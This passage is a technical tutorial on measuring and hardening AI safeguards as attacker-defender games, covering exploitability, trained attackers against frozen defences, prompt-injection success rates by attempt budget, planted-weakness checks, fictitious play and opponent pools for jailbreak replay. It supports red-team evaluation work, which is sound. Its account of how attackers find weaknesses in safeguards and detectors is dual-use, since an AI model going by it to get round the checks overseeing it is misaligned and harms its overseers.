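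NashConv extends the idea to any number of players by adding up what each could gain if only that player switched strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, it equals the duality gap. Papers define "exploitability" differently. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) uses the word for the whole sum, whereas *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) divides the sum by the number of players. The pair A2 and D2 would score 0.8 under the first definition and 0.4 under the second.

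### Training a fresh attacker

In a small table, a team can find the best response by trying every row. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for games where that is impossible. The method freezes the player under evaluation, making it part of the environment. The other player then faces a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can look for a best response. The learner combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and uses the frozen player's known strategy to estimate which hidden cards that player holds.

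The learner first played opponents whose exact exploitability could be computed or looked up. In most games, it won at least 95% of what a perfect opponent could win against random play, and in a two-player form of Texas hold'em it won 90%. Against approximate equilibrium strategies in seven small games, it won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a perfect opponent could.

For a safeguard, the procedure has four steps:

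1. Freeze the defence and its false-alarm limit, and set the attacker's budget in advance, including training compute, attempts per task and what the attacker may see.
2. Train several attackers from different starting points, preferably with more than one method.
3. Pick the most successful attacker on one set of test cases.
4. Measure that attacker on fresh cases, and report its success rate together with the budget.

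*NashDreamer* (2026) uses a similar protocol for game-playing strategies. It trains ten attackers against each frozen strategy for 3,000 steps and reports the best result instead of the average. This budget is a tenth of the steps used to train the longest-trained strategy in the evaluation, on the reasoning that beating a fixed opponent is easier than finding an equilibrium. The new attackers in the Go experiments also needed a fraction of the defender's compute.

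The choice of method can matter more than the budget. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports success rates for several kinds of attacker against the same small language model, before the researchers gave it any safety training. Two kinds succeeded in about 1% of attempts and two others in about 90%. A fifth averaged 66%, with a spread of ±47 points across three runs, which suggests that one run largely failed and the other two mostly succeeded. A team that had used only one of the weak methods, or only a failed run of the fifth, would have thought the model much safer than it was.

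The fresh cases in step 4 correct for luck. Suppose ten attackers all have a true success rate of 0.30 and each makes 100 attempts. The best of the ten will score about 0.37 on average because the results are noisy. On fresh cases, that attacker's expected score is 0.30 again.

An attacker may also be able to choose a different method for each task. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers, therefore recommends finding the strongest attack for each case and averaging over all cases. If one method succeeds on half the tasks and another succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 0.5, but an attacker who knows which to use for each task will always succeed. When outcomes are partly random, the team should use the first set of cases to make these choices too. Otherwise it in effect gives the attacker extra attempts.

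### Why the result is only a lower bound

The trained attacker ŷ is just one of the strategies that the attacker could use, so

u(ŷ, x) ≤ max over y of u(y, x)

A better attacker can raise the estimate but cannot lower the true worst case. Results for Slumbot, a strong poker program, show how much estimates from different attackers can differ. Timbers and colleagues compared their learner with earlier results from local best response, a simpler method that looks only a short way ahead and judges positions with a hand-written rule. The table gives each method's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets).

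| Method | Winnings against Slumbot |
|---|---|
| Local best response, two versions | 522 and 763 |
| Learned best response | 1,259 |
| Local best response restricted to passive play in the first two betting rounds, two versions | 3,763 and 4,020 |

The learner played against a reconstruction of Slumbot, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, an estimate based only on the first row would have understated Slumbot's weakness by a factor of at least five. The learner also missed most of the weakness exposed by a hand-tuned restriction, although it was more general and used much more computation.

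Successful and failed searches therefore support different conclusions. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. A success proves that the weakness exists. A completed search without a success rules out only what the search covered, and a search that ran out of time gives only a provisional result. Even the lower bound holds only if the successes are real, because a judge that counts harmless outputs as successes will inflate the rate. Someone should check a sample of the successful attacks by hand.

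### Reading success against budget

A single success rate gives no indication of what a larger budget would achieve. The team should measure the rate at several budgets, ideally doubling each time. Here are three constructed results:

| Attacker's budget | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defence Q | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
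| Defence R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

P's curve rises and then flattens, so this type of attacker has probably found what it can. Q looks safer than P up to a budget of 4 and is clearly worse from 8 onwards. Q's curve is still rising, so its worst case is unknown but probably above 0.45. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing for convergence by doubling the number of search steps. If the success rate still rises, the attack has not converged.

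R is the hardest to interpret. The defence may be excellent, or the attacker may never have had the first success it needs to learn from. Nasr and colleagues found that their trained attackers did badly at first, then improved rapidly after a few partial successes, so a lack of early progress is weak evidence of safety.

Timbers and colleagues ran into the same problem in Go. They trained best responses to two versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, which won roughly 20% of games against one version and 40% against the other. They then trained in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that searched only one line of play per move and gradually raising this to the full 800. The win rate rose to around 90%. The earlier win rates had been low mainly because it was hard to start learning. A red team can likewise train first against a weakened copy of the safeguard, then strengthen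 the copy step by step.

The time a learner takes to find a weakness is also informative. In a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with one that roughly approximates an equilibrium. Their exact exploitabilities were almost the same, at 1 and 1.01, but the learner took longer to exploit the approximate equilibrium. A weakness that takes longer to find may matter less if real attackers have little time or limited access.

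The budget can also be the number of attempts a finished attacker gets. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which tested the model against instructions planted in material it reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. The attack worked in the graphical interface, so it was not simply broken, but it may have been poorly suited to coding tasks.

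The rising figures also show that the cases differed greatly. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, 20 attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such differences to predict the results of larger budgets. They assume that each task has its own fixed success rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the share of tasks on which at least one of n attempts succeeds, then for large n and N

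S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the distribution to the observed successes, and it is small when many tasks are almost immune. If 100 attempts succeed on 40% of tasks, the formula predicts 76% for 1,000 attempts when α is 0.4, but only 52% when α is 0.1. In tests, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found that an attack with a lower success rate on the first attempt can overtake another within 15 attempts, so the strongest attacker at one budget may not be the strongest at a larger one. Their formula assumes independent attempts by an unchanging attacker, so it cannot predict what happens when an attacker learns a new method.

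Attempts also differ in how much compute they use. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots success rate against the average number of computing operations per attack. It reports the compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%, or infinity if it never does within the budget. On one model without safety training, three methods all reached 100% within ten steps, but the compute needed to reach 50% ranged from 9.2 to 59.3 trillion operations. A threshold much lower than 50% would be more useful for a safeguard against serious harm.

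### Planting a known weakness

The best way to find out whether a flat curve comes from a stuck search is to plant a known weakness and see whether the attacker finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They replaced the last layer of each defended classifier with one trained so that every test image had at least one misclassified variant within the attacker's reach. They then ran the attack from the defence's original evaluation on the modified classifier. If the attack fails to find these variants, its failure against the original classifier is little evidence that the defence is robust.

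Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find a planted weakness in at least 95% of cases, and the original attacks for 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One of these attacks found the weakness in only 4% of cases. After the researchers fixed a bug in its code and gave it more steps, it found the weakness every time. The repaired attack also cut the real defence's accuracy from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

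Some defences included a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, much as a monitor does in a safeguard. An attack that ignores the detector can pass the basic test if the detector rarely reacts to the modified classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added a reversed test, in which the attack has to find an input that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both tests must be taking the detector into account.

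The planted weakness must be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then running random attempts on the same version. If random attempts do nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative. One of the two flawed evaluations that passed did so because its test was too easy. The other used a sound attack with the wrong target, which the test could not catch, so an evaluation needs to pass the test but can still be flawed if it does.

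Planting weaknesses of several sizes shows how small a weakness the search can detect. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), on learning to bid in takeover auctions, mixes an equilibrium strategy with random play in known proportions and checks whether its trained attackers recover the known exploitability. It then takes a measured exploitability of zero in a larger game to mean that the true exploitability is too small for the method to detect, not that the attackers were weak. In the running example, a defence that uses D1 with probability λ and D4 otherwise has an exploitability of 0.65λ. If new attackers do no better than 0.25 against this defence when λ = 10%, the search is missing a weakness worth 6.5 percentage points.

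For a real safeguard, someone outside the red team can add a few flaws of different difficulty to a test copy and see which ones the new attackers find. Three cheaper checks can catch a badly broken search:

- The new attacker should succeed easily when the safeguard is switched off.
- It should beat random attempts with the same budget.
- It should do at least as well against the frozen defence as the loop's own latest attacker does.

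*NashDreamer* uses a version of the third check. It flags any result in which the new attacker does worse than the existing opponent, because this means the search did not find the best available attacker.

### Minimising exploitability directly

A team that can estimate exploitability can also train the defender to reduce it. An earlier method, exploitability descent, repeatedly computes the best response to the current strategy and adjusts the strategy to do better against it. This approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but finding a new best response at every step usually takes too much computation. Martin and Sandholm therefore propose two ways to train approximate best responses alongside the strategies.

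One way to estimate what a new attacker could gain is to use a neural network that takes the players' current strategies as input and outputs a response for each player. Ordinary training can cycle because each side has to relearn its response whenever the other changes. The network can store different responses to different strategies, so it doesn't have to relearn them each time.

The other keeps an ensemble of several responses per player. In attack-defence terms, the defender minimises

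max over j of u(yⱼ, x)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the attackers in the ensemble. At first, one attacker could come to dominate, so that the others stopped learning. Martin and Sandholm solved this by training every attacker at each step and giving more weight to the more successful ones.

The running example shows why even a small ensemble helps. The defender's best choice against A2 alone is D2, which starts the cycle. Its best choice against any two of the three attacks is D4, though it still has to be able to find D4. No mixture of specialists holds both attacks to 0.25.

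Martin and Sandholm compared their two methods with earlier ones, running 64 trials per experiment. The new methods did best in a security game where a defender places one or two guards on a square and an attacker picks a point far from them. They also approached equilibrium fastest in rock-paper-scissors and in two-player Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. In a three-player coin game and in a game where fictitious play is known to fail, only the new methods converged.

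These problems are tiny compared with a language model. Each trial ran on a single graphics processor, and two-player Kuhn poker needs only 24 numbers to describe both strategies. A network that takes all of a language model's parameters as input is hardly practical. The ensemble seems more feasible at that scale, but its ten responses per player would mean training ten attackers at once. With enough hardware, they could train in parallel, which would save time but not compute.

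### Keeping one attacker out of the loop

Training against an exploitability estimate can lower the estimate without lowering the true worst case, because the defence may only become harder for this particular attacker to learn against. Carlini and colleagues warn that a classifier can overfit to its training attack in this way, for instance by hiding the signal that guides the attack's search. They advise against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it was originally the strongest one known.

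The combined defence from the overfitting example has the same problem. Training against an ensemble of A1, A2 and A3 would favour the combined defence over D4, even though A4 usually gets past it.

A milder form occurs even without training. Suppose a blue team tests ten versions of a defence against the same attacker and keeps the one with the lowest measured attack success rate. If all ten have a true rate of 0.30 and face 100 attempts each, the chosen version's measured rate will average about 0.23.

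The remedy is to have people outside the loop build a separate final attacker, preferably on a different base model and with a different search method, because a near-copy of the loop's attacker would have the same blind spots. They should know exactly how the defence works. They train the attacker only after the defence is final, and the blue team doesn't use it to choose between versions. Like a held-out family of attacks, the final attacker provides only one valid test, so the team needs a new attacker after any repair based on the result.

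*CHASE* gives a partial estimate by testing its defender against five existing attack methods that were not used in its training. Several became much less successful, but the defender got slightly worse at resisting harmful requests in other languages. A set of fixed, hand-written attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time. The defender refused none of 100 harmless requests, but its score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, so a final evaluation should also measure answer quality. The five methods are general-purpose and were not trained against this defender, so an attacker trained against the finished version might do considerably better.

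## Training against the whole history of opponents

A blue team that trains only against the latest attacker can undo an old repair without noticing, because the attack that prompted the repair is no longer in the training data. The obvious remedy is to keep old opponents in training. Fictitious play, which the mathematician George W. Brown published in 1951, is the simplest exact version of this remedy. In every round, each side plays a best response to the average of everything the other side has played so far.

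### The rule and a worked run

After t rounds, let yₜ be the average of the attacker's past choices and xₜ the average of the defender's. The next choices are

aₜ₊₁ = the attack a that maximizes u(a, xₜ)

dₜ₊₁ = the defence d that minimizes u(yₜ, d)

and the averages become

yₜ₊₁ = (t·yₜ + aₜ₊₁)/(t + 1) and xₜ₊₁ = (t·xₜ + dₜ₊₁)/(t + 1)

Here is the rule applied to the example table, starting from A1 and D1. Both sides move at the same time, and ties go to the lower-numbered strategy. The average defence is a random draw from all the defences played so far, with a new draw for each attempt.

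| Round | Attack | Defence | Worst case of the latest defence | Worst case of the average defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | A2 | D1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 3 | A2 | D4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 4 | A2 | D2 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 5 | A2 | D2 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 6 | A3 | D2 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| 7 | A3 | D4 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 8 | A3 | D4 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 9 | A3 | D4 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| 10 | A3 | D4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

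When the defender chooses for round 3, the history contains A1 and A2 equally. D2 would hold that mixture to 0.3 and D4 to 0.25, so the defender picks D4, which it never chooses when training against only the latest opponent. It drops D4 in round 4, because A2 now makes up two thirds of the attacks so far and D2 holds that history to 0.23. D4 becomes the best response again only after the attacker has moved to A3.

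The average defence improves over the longer run and approaches the value of the game, 0.25. Its worst case is 0.40 after 20 rounds and 0.29 after 100, when D4 makes up 88% of it. The latest defence doesn't settle. The defender returns to D3 in rounds 17 to 20, to D1 in rounds 60 to 62 and to D2 in rounds 191 to 193. A team that deployed the defender from round 18 would get D3, which has a worst case of 0.9, while the average of the first 18 defences has a worst case of 0.37. The team should either deploy the average, which means keeping every saved defender and hiding which one is drawn, or use the cross-play table to find a single saved defender that does well against every attack, which in this game is D4.

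The attacker's average doesn't settle either. A1 makes up about 70% of all attacks by round 61, A2 by round 192 and A3 by round 592. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proved that such swings are unavoidable in some games, however the players break ties. One condition is that a player has a whole region of equilibrium strategies, all of which use every option. Moon builds such games by adding a column of equal numbers below the game's value, and D4 was added to the example in the same way. The theorem would apply to the example if D4 let each attack through at a rate of 0.4 instead of 0.25. A mixture of attacks that keeps changing therefore doesn't prove that a loop is failing.

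In most hardening loops the teams alternate, and the blue team responds to an attack it has just seen. Berger, in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's own version also alternated and that the simultaneous form is a later convention. In the alternating loop that starts from D1, the defender reaches D4 in round 2, one round earlier than above, and switches to D3 in round 3.

### What the theorems guarantee

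Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every zero-sum game with a finite payoff table. The duality gap between the two players' average strategies shrinks to zero, so the worst-case result of the average defence approaches the value of the game.

This guarantee still holds with a penalty for false alarms, because the teams can add the penalty to the columns and treat the game as zero-sum. By the same argument, it holds when the attacker faces a penalty that depends only on the attack.

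Convergence can fail when the two sides' interests differ in other ways. Lloyd Shapley gave the first examples in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). In one game of this kind, which resembles rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 2, the loser gets 1, and both get nothing for a tie, so the players share an interest in avoiding ties. From some starting points, they cycle forever and their average strategies never converge. But Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started one such game from random mixed strategies and reached equilibrium about a third of the time.

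Robinson's theorem also requires both sides to follow the rule. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) explain in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that a player who best-responds to past averages can do badly, round after round, against an opponent who behaves differently. If the blue team has only the three specialists, an attacker who can calculate which one it will choose next will succeed at a rate of 0.9 every time. The blue team can avoid this by adding random noise to the past totals before choosing. The team running a training loop controls both sides and can make them follow the rule. An outside attacker then faces the finished average, and the attacker's learning rule no longer matters as long as the draw from that average stays hidden.

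### How fast the averages converge

Robinson's proof implies only slow convergence. With m attacks and n defences, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game, and his conjecture stayed open for more than fifty years.

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found the first exception. In their game, each of n defences stops every attack except one, which always succeeds. If the players break ties in the least helpful way, the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). This left open a weaker form of the conjecture, in which ties are broken by a fixed rule. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the t^(−1/2) rate under such a rule for the same game and for versions in which the unblocked attacks succeed at different rates. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras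 and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same rate for a large family of games like rock-paper-scissors. Their result holds under any rule for ties but requires both players to start from the same strategy.

The weaker form is false too. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten strategies per player in which no ties occur after the first round and the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players work through one copy at a time, and each copy cancels some of the progress made in the others.

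Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that the rate can be as slow as t^(−1/k) for any whole number k ≥ 2, so no single power of t bounds the gap in all zero-sum games. Their games have (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player (20 for k = 4) and, again, no ties after the first round. The researchers developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked it in the proof language Lean.

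| Rate | Extra rounds needed to halve the gap | Extra rounds needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | 4 times as many in total | 100 times as many in total |
| t^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| t^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |

These rates matter less for a loop of ten rounds, because they describe what happens after very many rounds and their constant factors depend on the game. In Wang's game, the players spend more than 1,300 rounds in the first copy of rock-paper-scissors before they move to the second, so a ten-round loop would end before the slow part.

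The example without D4 better shows what ten rounds can achieve. With only the specialists, the game is rock-paper-scissors with the columns relabelled. Suppose play starts from A1 and D2, and the attacker breaks ties in the order A1, A3, A2 and the defender in the order D2, D1, D3. Each side then plays its strategies in streaks of one round, three rounds, five rounds, and so on. The value of the game is 0.5, and the average defence has a worst case of 0.59 after nine rounds and 0.51 after 900. Most of the improvement over a single specialist's 0.9 comes early, and the last few points would take hundreds of rounds. A team with ten rounds should expect a mixture much better than its latest defender but short of equilibrium, and it should measure the remaining gap.

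A team can also change how much weight each new strategy gets. Fictitious play sets it to 1/(t + 1). In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) choose the weight that minimizes the duality gap, with a small lower bound on the weight to keep the process from getting stuck. They proved that the gap then shrinks as 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game. Calculating the gap requires the whole table of results, so the method suits saved strategies better than live training.

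### Pools of saved opponents

Fictitious play needs an exact best response and an exact average, and neither is available for a large model. Fictitious self-play replaces the best response with reinforcement learning, and can replace the average with random draws from a pool of saved opponents, called checkpoints. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a StarCraft II training system, justifies the pool as a sampled version of fictitious play. If the pool holds one checkpoint per round and each is equally likely to be drawn, the learner faces the opponent's average strategy. Researchers in artificial evolution use a similar pool, the hall of fame, which keeps the best individual of each generation as an opponent for later ones.

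Averaging the parameters of ten saved models would not produce the average of their behaviour. To deploy that average behaviour, a team must either keep all ten models and pick among them at random, or train another model to imitate their average behaviour. DREAM, a learning algorithm for games with hidden information, includes a separate network for this imitation.

A learner that trains against a uniform pool spends much of its training on opponents it can no longer learn from. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of fictitious self-play, and adds that some past versions are too strong to learn from. The learner also adapts slowly to new threats. In round 10, the newest attacker appears in only a tenth of the training attempts. If that attacker succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine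 each succeed 2% of the time, the defender spends nine tenths of its training on attackers it already stops almost every time.

### Weighting the pool

For AlphaStar, DeepMind replaced the uniform draw with prioritized fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how well the learner does against them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula. If x_j is the learner's win rate against opponent j, then

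probability of drawing j = f(x_j) / Σ f(x_i)

where the sum runs over the pool. One choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that still win. Another is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours even matches. When a defender is learning, 1 − x is the attack success rate s, so the two choices become s^p and s(1 − s). Here is how they would divide a defender's training among four saved attackers:

| Success rate against the current defence | Uniform | s | s² | s(1 − s) |
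|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 7% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 33% | 23% | 56% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 59% | 76% | 20% |

The even-match rule makes sense when a learner gains nothing from hopeless games. But it trains a safeguard no more against an attack that succeeds nine times in ten than against one that succeeds once in ten. A blue team should normally prefer a rule whose weights rise with s, and use even matches only if the defender cannot learn from its strongest attackers.

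A steep rule can cause cycling even when every attack remains in the pool. Suppose the pool holds A1, A2 and A3 and the current defence is D1. With p = 1 or p = 2, the best response to the weighted pool is D4. All three attacks then succeed equally often, so their weights become equal and the defence stays at D4. With p = 3, A2 gets 85% of the weight and D2 becomes the best response, with a weighted attack success rate of 0.22. The defence then moves from D2 to D3 and back to D1, as it did with no history. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover prioritized sampling, so a team that uses it has to check the cross-play table for cycling.

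In *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, the learner plays 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against a limited pool of past checkpoints, with more weight on those that beat it. Each time the system saves a checkpoint, it plays extra evaluation games to update the win rates, because the weights would otherwise reflect an earlier version of the learner. A new checkpoint that replaces an old one starts with a win rate of 0.5 instead of inheriting the old one's record.

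There is less evidence that weighting helps than its popularity suggests. *Syllabus* (2024), a software library for ordering training tasks, compared latest-only, uniform and prioritized selection of opponents in a laser-tag game and found no difference. But the run lasted only 4,000 updates, with a new checkpoint every 800. The test opponent also moved at random, so the results can't show whether a learner had forgotten how to beat a skilled one.

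Which opponents are in the pool may matter as much as how they are weighted. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens and varied how often they played fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. The agents trained with more outside play were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents in the test: a random player, a rule-based program and two language models. But they averaged only 17.7th out of 20 in a playoff among the trained agents. A pool of only the loop's own attackers can likewise give good results inside the loop and poor ones outside it. If a blue team adds outside attackers to the pool, it needs different ones for the final test.

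### Replaying past failures

Language-model loops often save individual attacks, as DACE does in its replay pool, instead of whole attackers. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model as both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is one minus that, so the game is zero-sum.

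The system keeps two pools of failures. One holds attacks that the defender failed to stop, and the other holds harmful goals for which the attacker found no working attack. It chooses what to replay by the priority

(1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the latest reward on that item, n is how often the system has replayed it, N is the size of the pool and c is a constant. The first term favours unsolved items and the second favours neglected ones. In a pool of 100 with c = 0.5, an attack that still fully succeeds after nine replays has a priority of 1.34. An attack that half succeeded and has had no replays scores 1.57, so it comes first.

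Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested four models against six existing attack methods. Replay lowered the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points depending on the model. The evidence for the priority rule is weaker, because the version without it did slightly better than the full system in four of the 24 cases. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that the full system had the lowest rate in every case. Attack success rates were low even without replay, averaging 5.1% on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, compared with 2.0% for the full system.

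The rule for dropping items is risky. Each replay overwrites an item's old reward with the new one, and the item leaves the pool as soon as its reward reaches a threshold. One lucky refusal can therefore remove an attack that usually works. Even after a correct removal, the defender may later become vulnerable to the attack again, and nothing in the pool would show it.

Replaying stored attacks protects against forgetting but does little against overfitting, because the wording of the attacks never changes. Saving whole attackers takes more storage and computing, so a reasonable compromise is to replay many stored attacks and keep a few attackers whose methods differ.

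### Fictitious play in words

*Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule without training any model. Each player's strategy is a written plan. In each of four rounds, a language model summarizes every player's past plans, then writes each player a new plan that responds to the summaries of the other players' plans. Each player's final plan is a summary of its own past plans. The researchers tested the method on 13 games and negotiations, with eight random seeds.

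They also ran a version that responds only to the latest plan, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons, using language models, between responding to the whole history and ignoring it. To measure robustness, they froze each plan and let an attacking language model rewrite its own plan over ten rounds, with four matches per round. The score is the frozen plan's lowest payoff in any round.

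| | Average payoff against the other methods | Lowest payoff against the evolving attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the whole history | 0.533 | 0.421 |
| Response to the latest plan | 0.491 | 0.374 |

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the one large exception to the averages. The latest-plan version scored 0.469 for robustness there, and the full version only 0.125. Betraying the other player is the best choice in each round of that game, whatever the other player does. The latest-plan version quickly reached constant betrayal, while the full version kept mixing in its earlier, more cooperative plans. Excluding this game raises the full version's average lead in robustness from 0.05 to 0.08. History can slow a player down when a single strategy is best, so it is most useful in games without one.

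The attacker in this test was probably weak. Most frozen plans had their worst result in rounds 2 to 4, and the attacker often did worse after that, which Shen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They conclude that ten rounds are enough for most methods, but an attacker that gets worse after round 4 may have stopped searching well before finding the real worst case.

A written summary is also a poor substitute for a mixture of strategies, because it can easily describe an opponent who blends A1 and A2 when the real opponent plays each half the time. A red or blue team that uses this method should give the model several past strategies separately, with their frequencies, and score the new strategy against each.

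### How much history, what weights and when to drop an opponent

If the history is too short, the cycle returns in a milder form. When both sides in the alternating example respond only to the last two opponents, the defender switches between D4 and a specialist forever. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* describes games in which gradually forgetting the past, with a little randomness, works better than remembering everything. But the players in those games are trying to coordinate, whereas an attacker benefits from whatever the defender forgets. Keeping the whole history is the safer default for a blue team, at least in a loop of ten or twenty rounds, where storage is rarely the limit.

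A team can keep every past opponent without giving each entry equal weight. In the worked run, the defender left D4 in round 4 only because A2 appeared twice in the history. If each distinct attack had counted once, the defender would have stayed at D4 from round 3 onwards. Teams can find duplicates by comparing attackers' rows in the cross-play table. If two attackers have almost the same success rates against every defender, the second adds little. But different attacks can also have matching rows when all the saved defenders share a weakness, so the team should compare the attack methods before merging two attackers.

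A mixture of rules is a sensible way to weight opponents at first. A blue team might start by drawing half of its opponents from the latest attackers, 30% in proportion to their current success rate, and 20% uniformly from the whole pool. The uniform draws keep every old attack in training and let the team notice when a beaten attack starts to work again.

An opponent should leave regular training only after enough testing to show that it rarely succeeds. If an attacker fails in all of 60 independent attempts, its true success rate is probably below 5%. The team can then move it to a reserve, test it again every few rounds, and return it to the pool if its success rate rises. Deleting the attacker saves little, and the team could no longer use it to check whether the defender has forgotten how to stop it.

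Each bad choice leaves signs in the training records:

| Sign | Likely cause | Change to make |
|---|---|---|
| The defender stops nearly every attack it meets in training, but new attackers still succeed | The pool contains mostly beaten opponents | Give more weight to current success rates, or add outside attackers |
| A beaten attack starts working again | The weights are too steep, or the attack left the pool too early | Raise the uniform share and restore the attack |
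| The same few defences keep returning | The history is too short, or the weights are too steep | Lengthen the history or lower p |
| The defender makes no progress against its most frequent opponents | Those opponents are too strong to learn from | Mix in weaker versions of the same attacks |

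## Training against an equilibrium mixture of opponents

The weighting rules described so far set each opponent's share of training by its age or by how often it currently succeeds. The team can instead calculate the shares by solving the cross-play table as a small zero-sum game. Each side then trains against the other side's equilibrium mixture.

The double oracle algorithm works this way. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, proposed it for planning a robot's route past hidden sensors. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm is "double" because each side has one. It has four steps:

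1. Start with one attack and one defence, and measure the attack success rate.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium mixture on each side.
3. Find the best attack against the defender's mixture and the best defence against the attacker's mixture, searching all possible strategies and not only those in the table.
4. If neither improves on the result inside the table, stop. Otherwise add the new strategies, fill in the missing entries and go back to step 2.

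### A worked run

Here is the algorithm on the example table, starting from A1 and D1:

| Pass | Attacker's mixture | Defender's mixture | Success rate inside the table | Best attack against the defender's mixture | Best defence against the attacker's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | D1 | 0.10 | A2, 0.90 | D1, 0.10 |
| 2 | A2 | D1 | 0.90 | A2, 0.90 | D2, 0.10 |
| 3 | 2/3 A1, 1/3 A2 | 1/3 D1, 2/3 D2 | 0.37 | A3, 0.77 | D4, 0.25 |
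| 4 | 1/3 each of A1, A2, A3 | D4 | 0.25 | All equal, 0.25 | D4, 0.25 |

In pass 3, the table holds A1, A2, D1 and D2, and the defender's mixture limits both known attacks to a success rate of 0.37. A3, which is not yet in the table, succeeds against the same mixture at a rate of 0.77, so a blue team that looked only at the table would underestimate its risk. The algorithm adds A3 and D4, and the defender's worst case falls to 0.25.

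The last two columns also give bounds on the value of the game. After pass 3 the team knows that the value is between 0.25 and 0.77, and after pass 4 the bounds are equal. The difference between the bounds is the duality gap, which the team can use to track the algorithm's progress. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping once the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Ties can make the algorithm run longer. The attacker has many equilibrium mixtures in pass 4, and a solver may return any of them. If it returns the even mixture in the table, the defender has no better response to add. But A3 alone is also an equilibrium strategy, and D3 would hold A3 to 0.1. If the solver returned A3, the algorithm would add D3 and make another pass. The defender would still play D4, so the tie would add some training without reducing security.

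Without D4, the algorithm would have to add all three attacks and all three specialists before it reached the even mixtures and a worst case of 0.5. The algorithm saves work only when the equilibrium uses a small fraction of the available strategies.

### From exact best responses to trained ones

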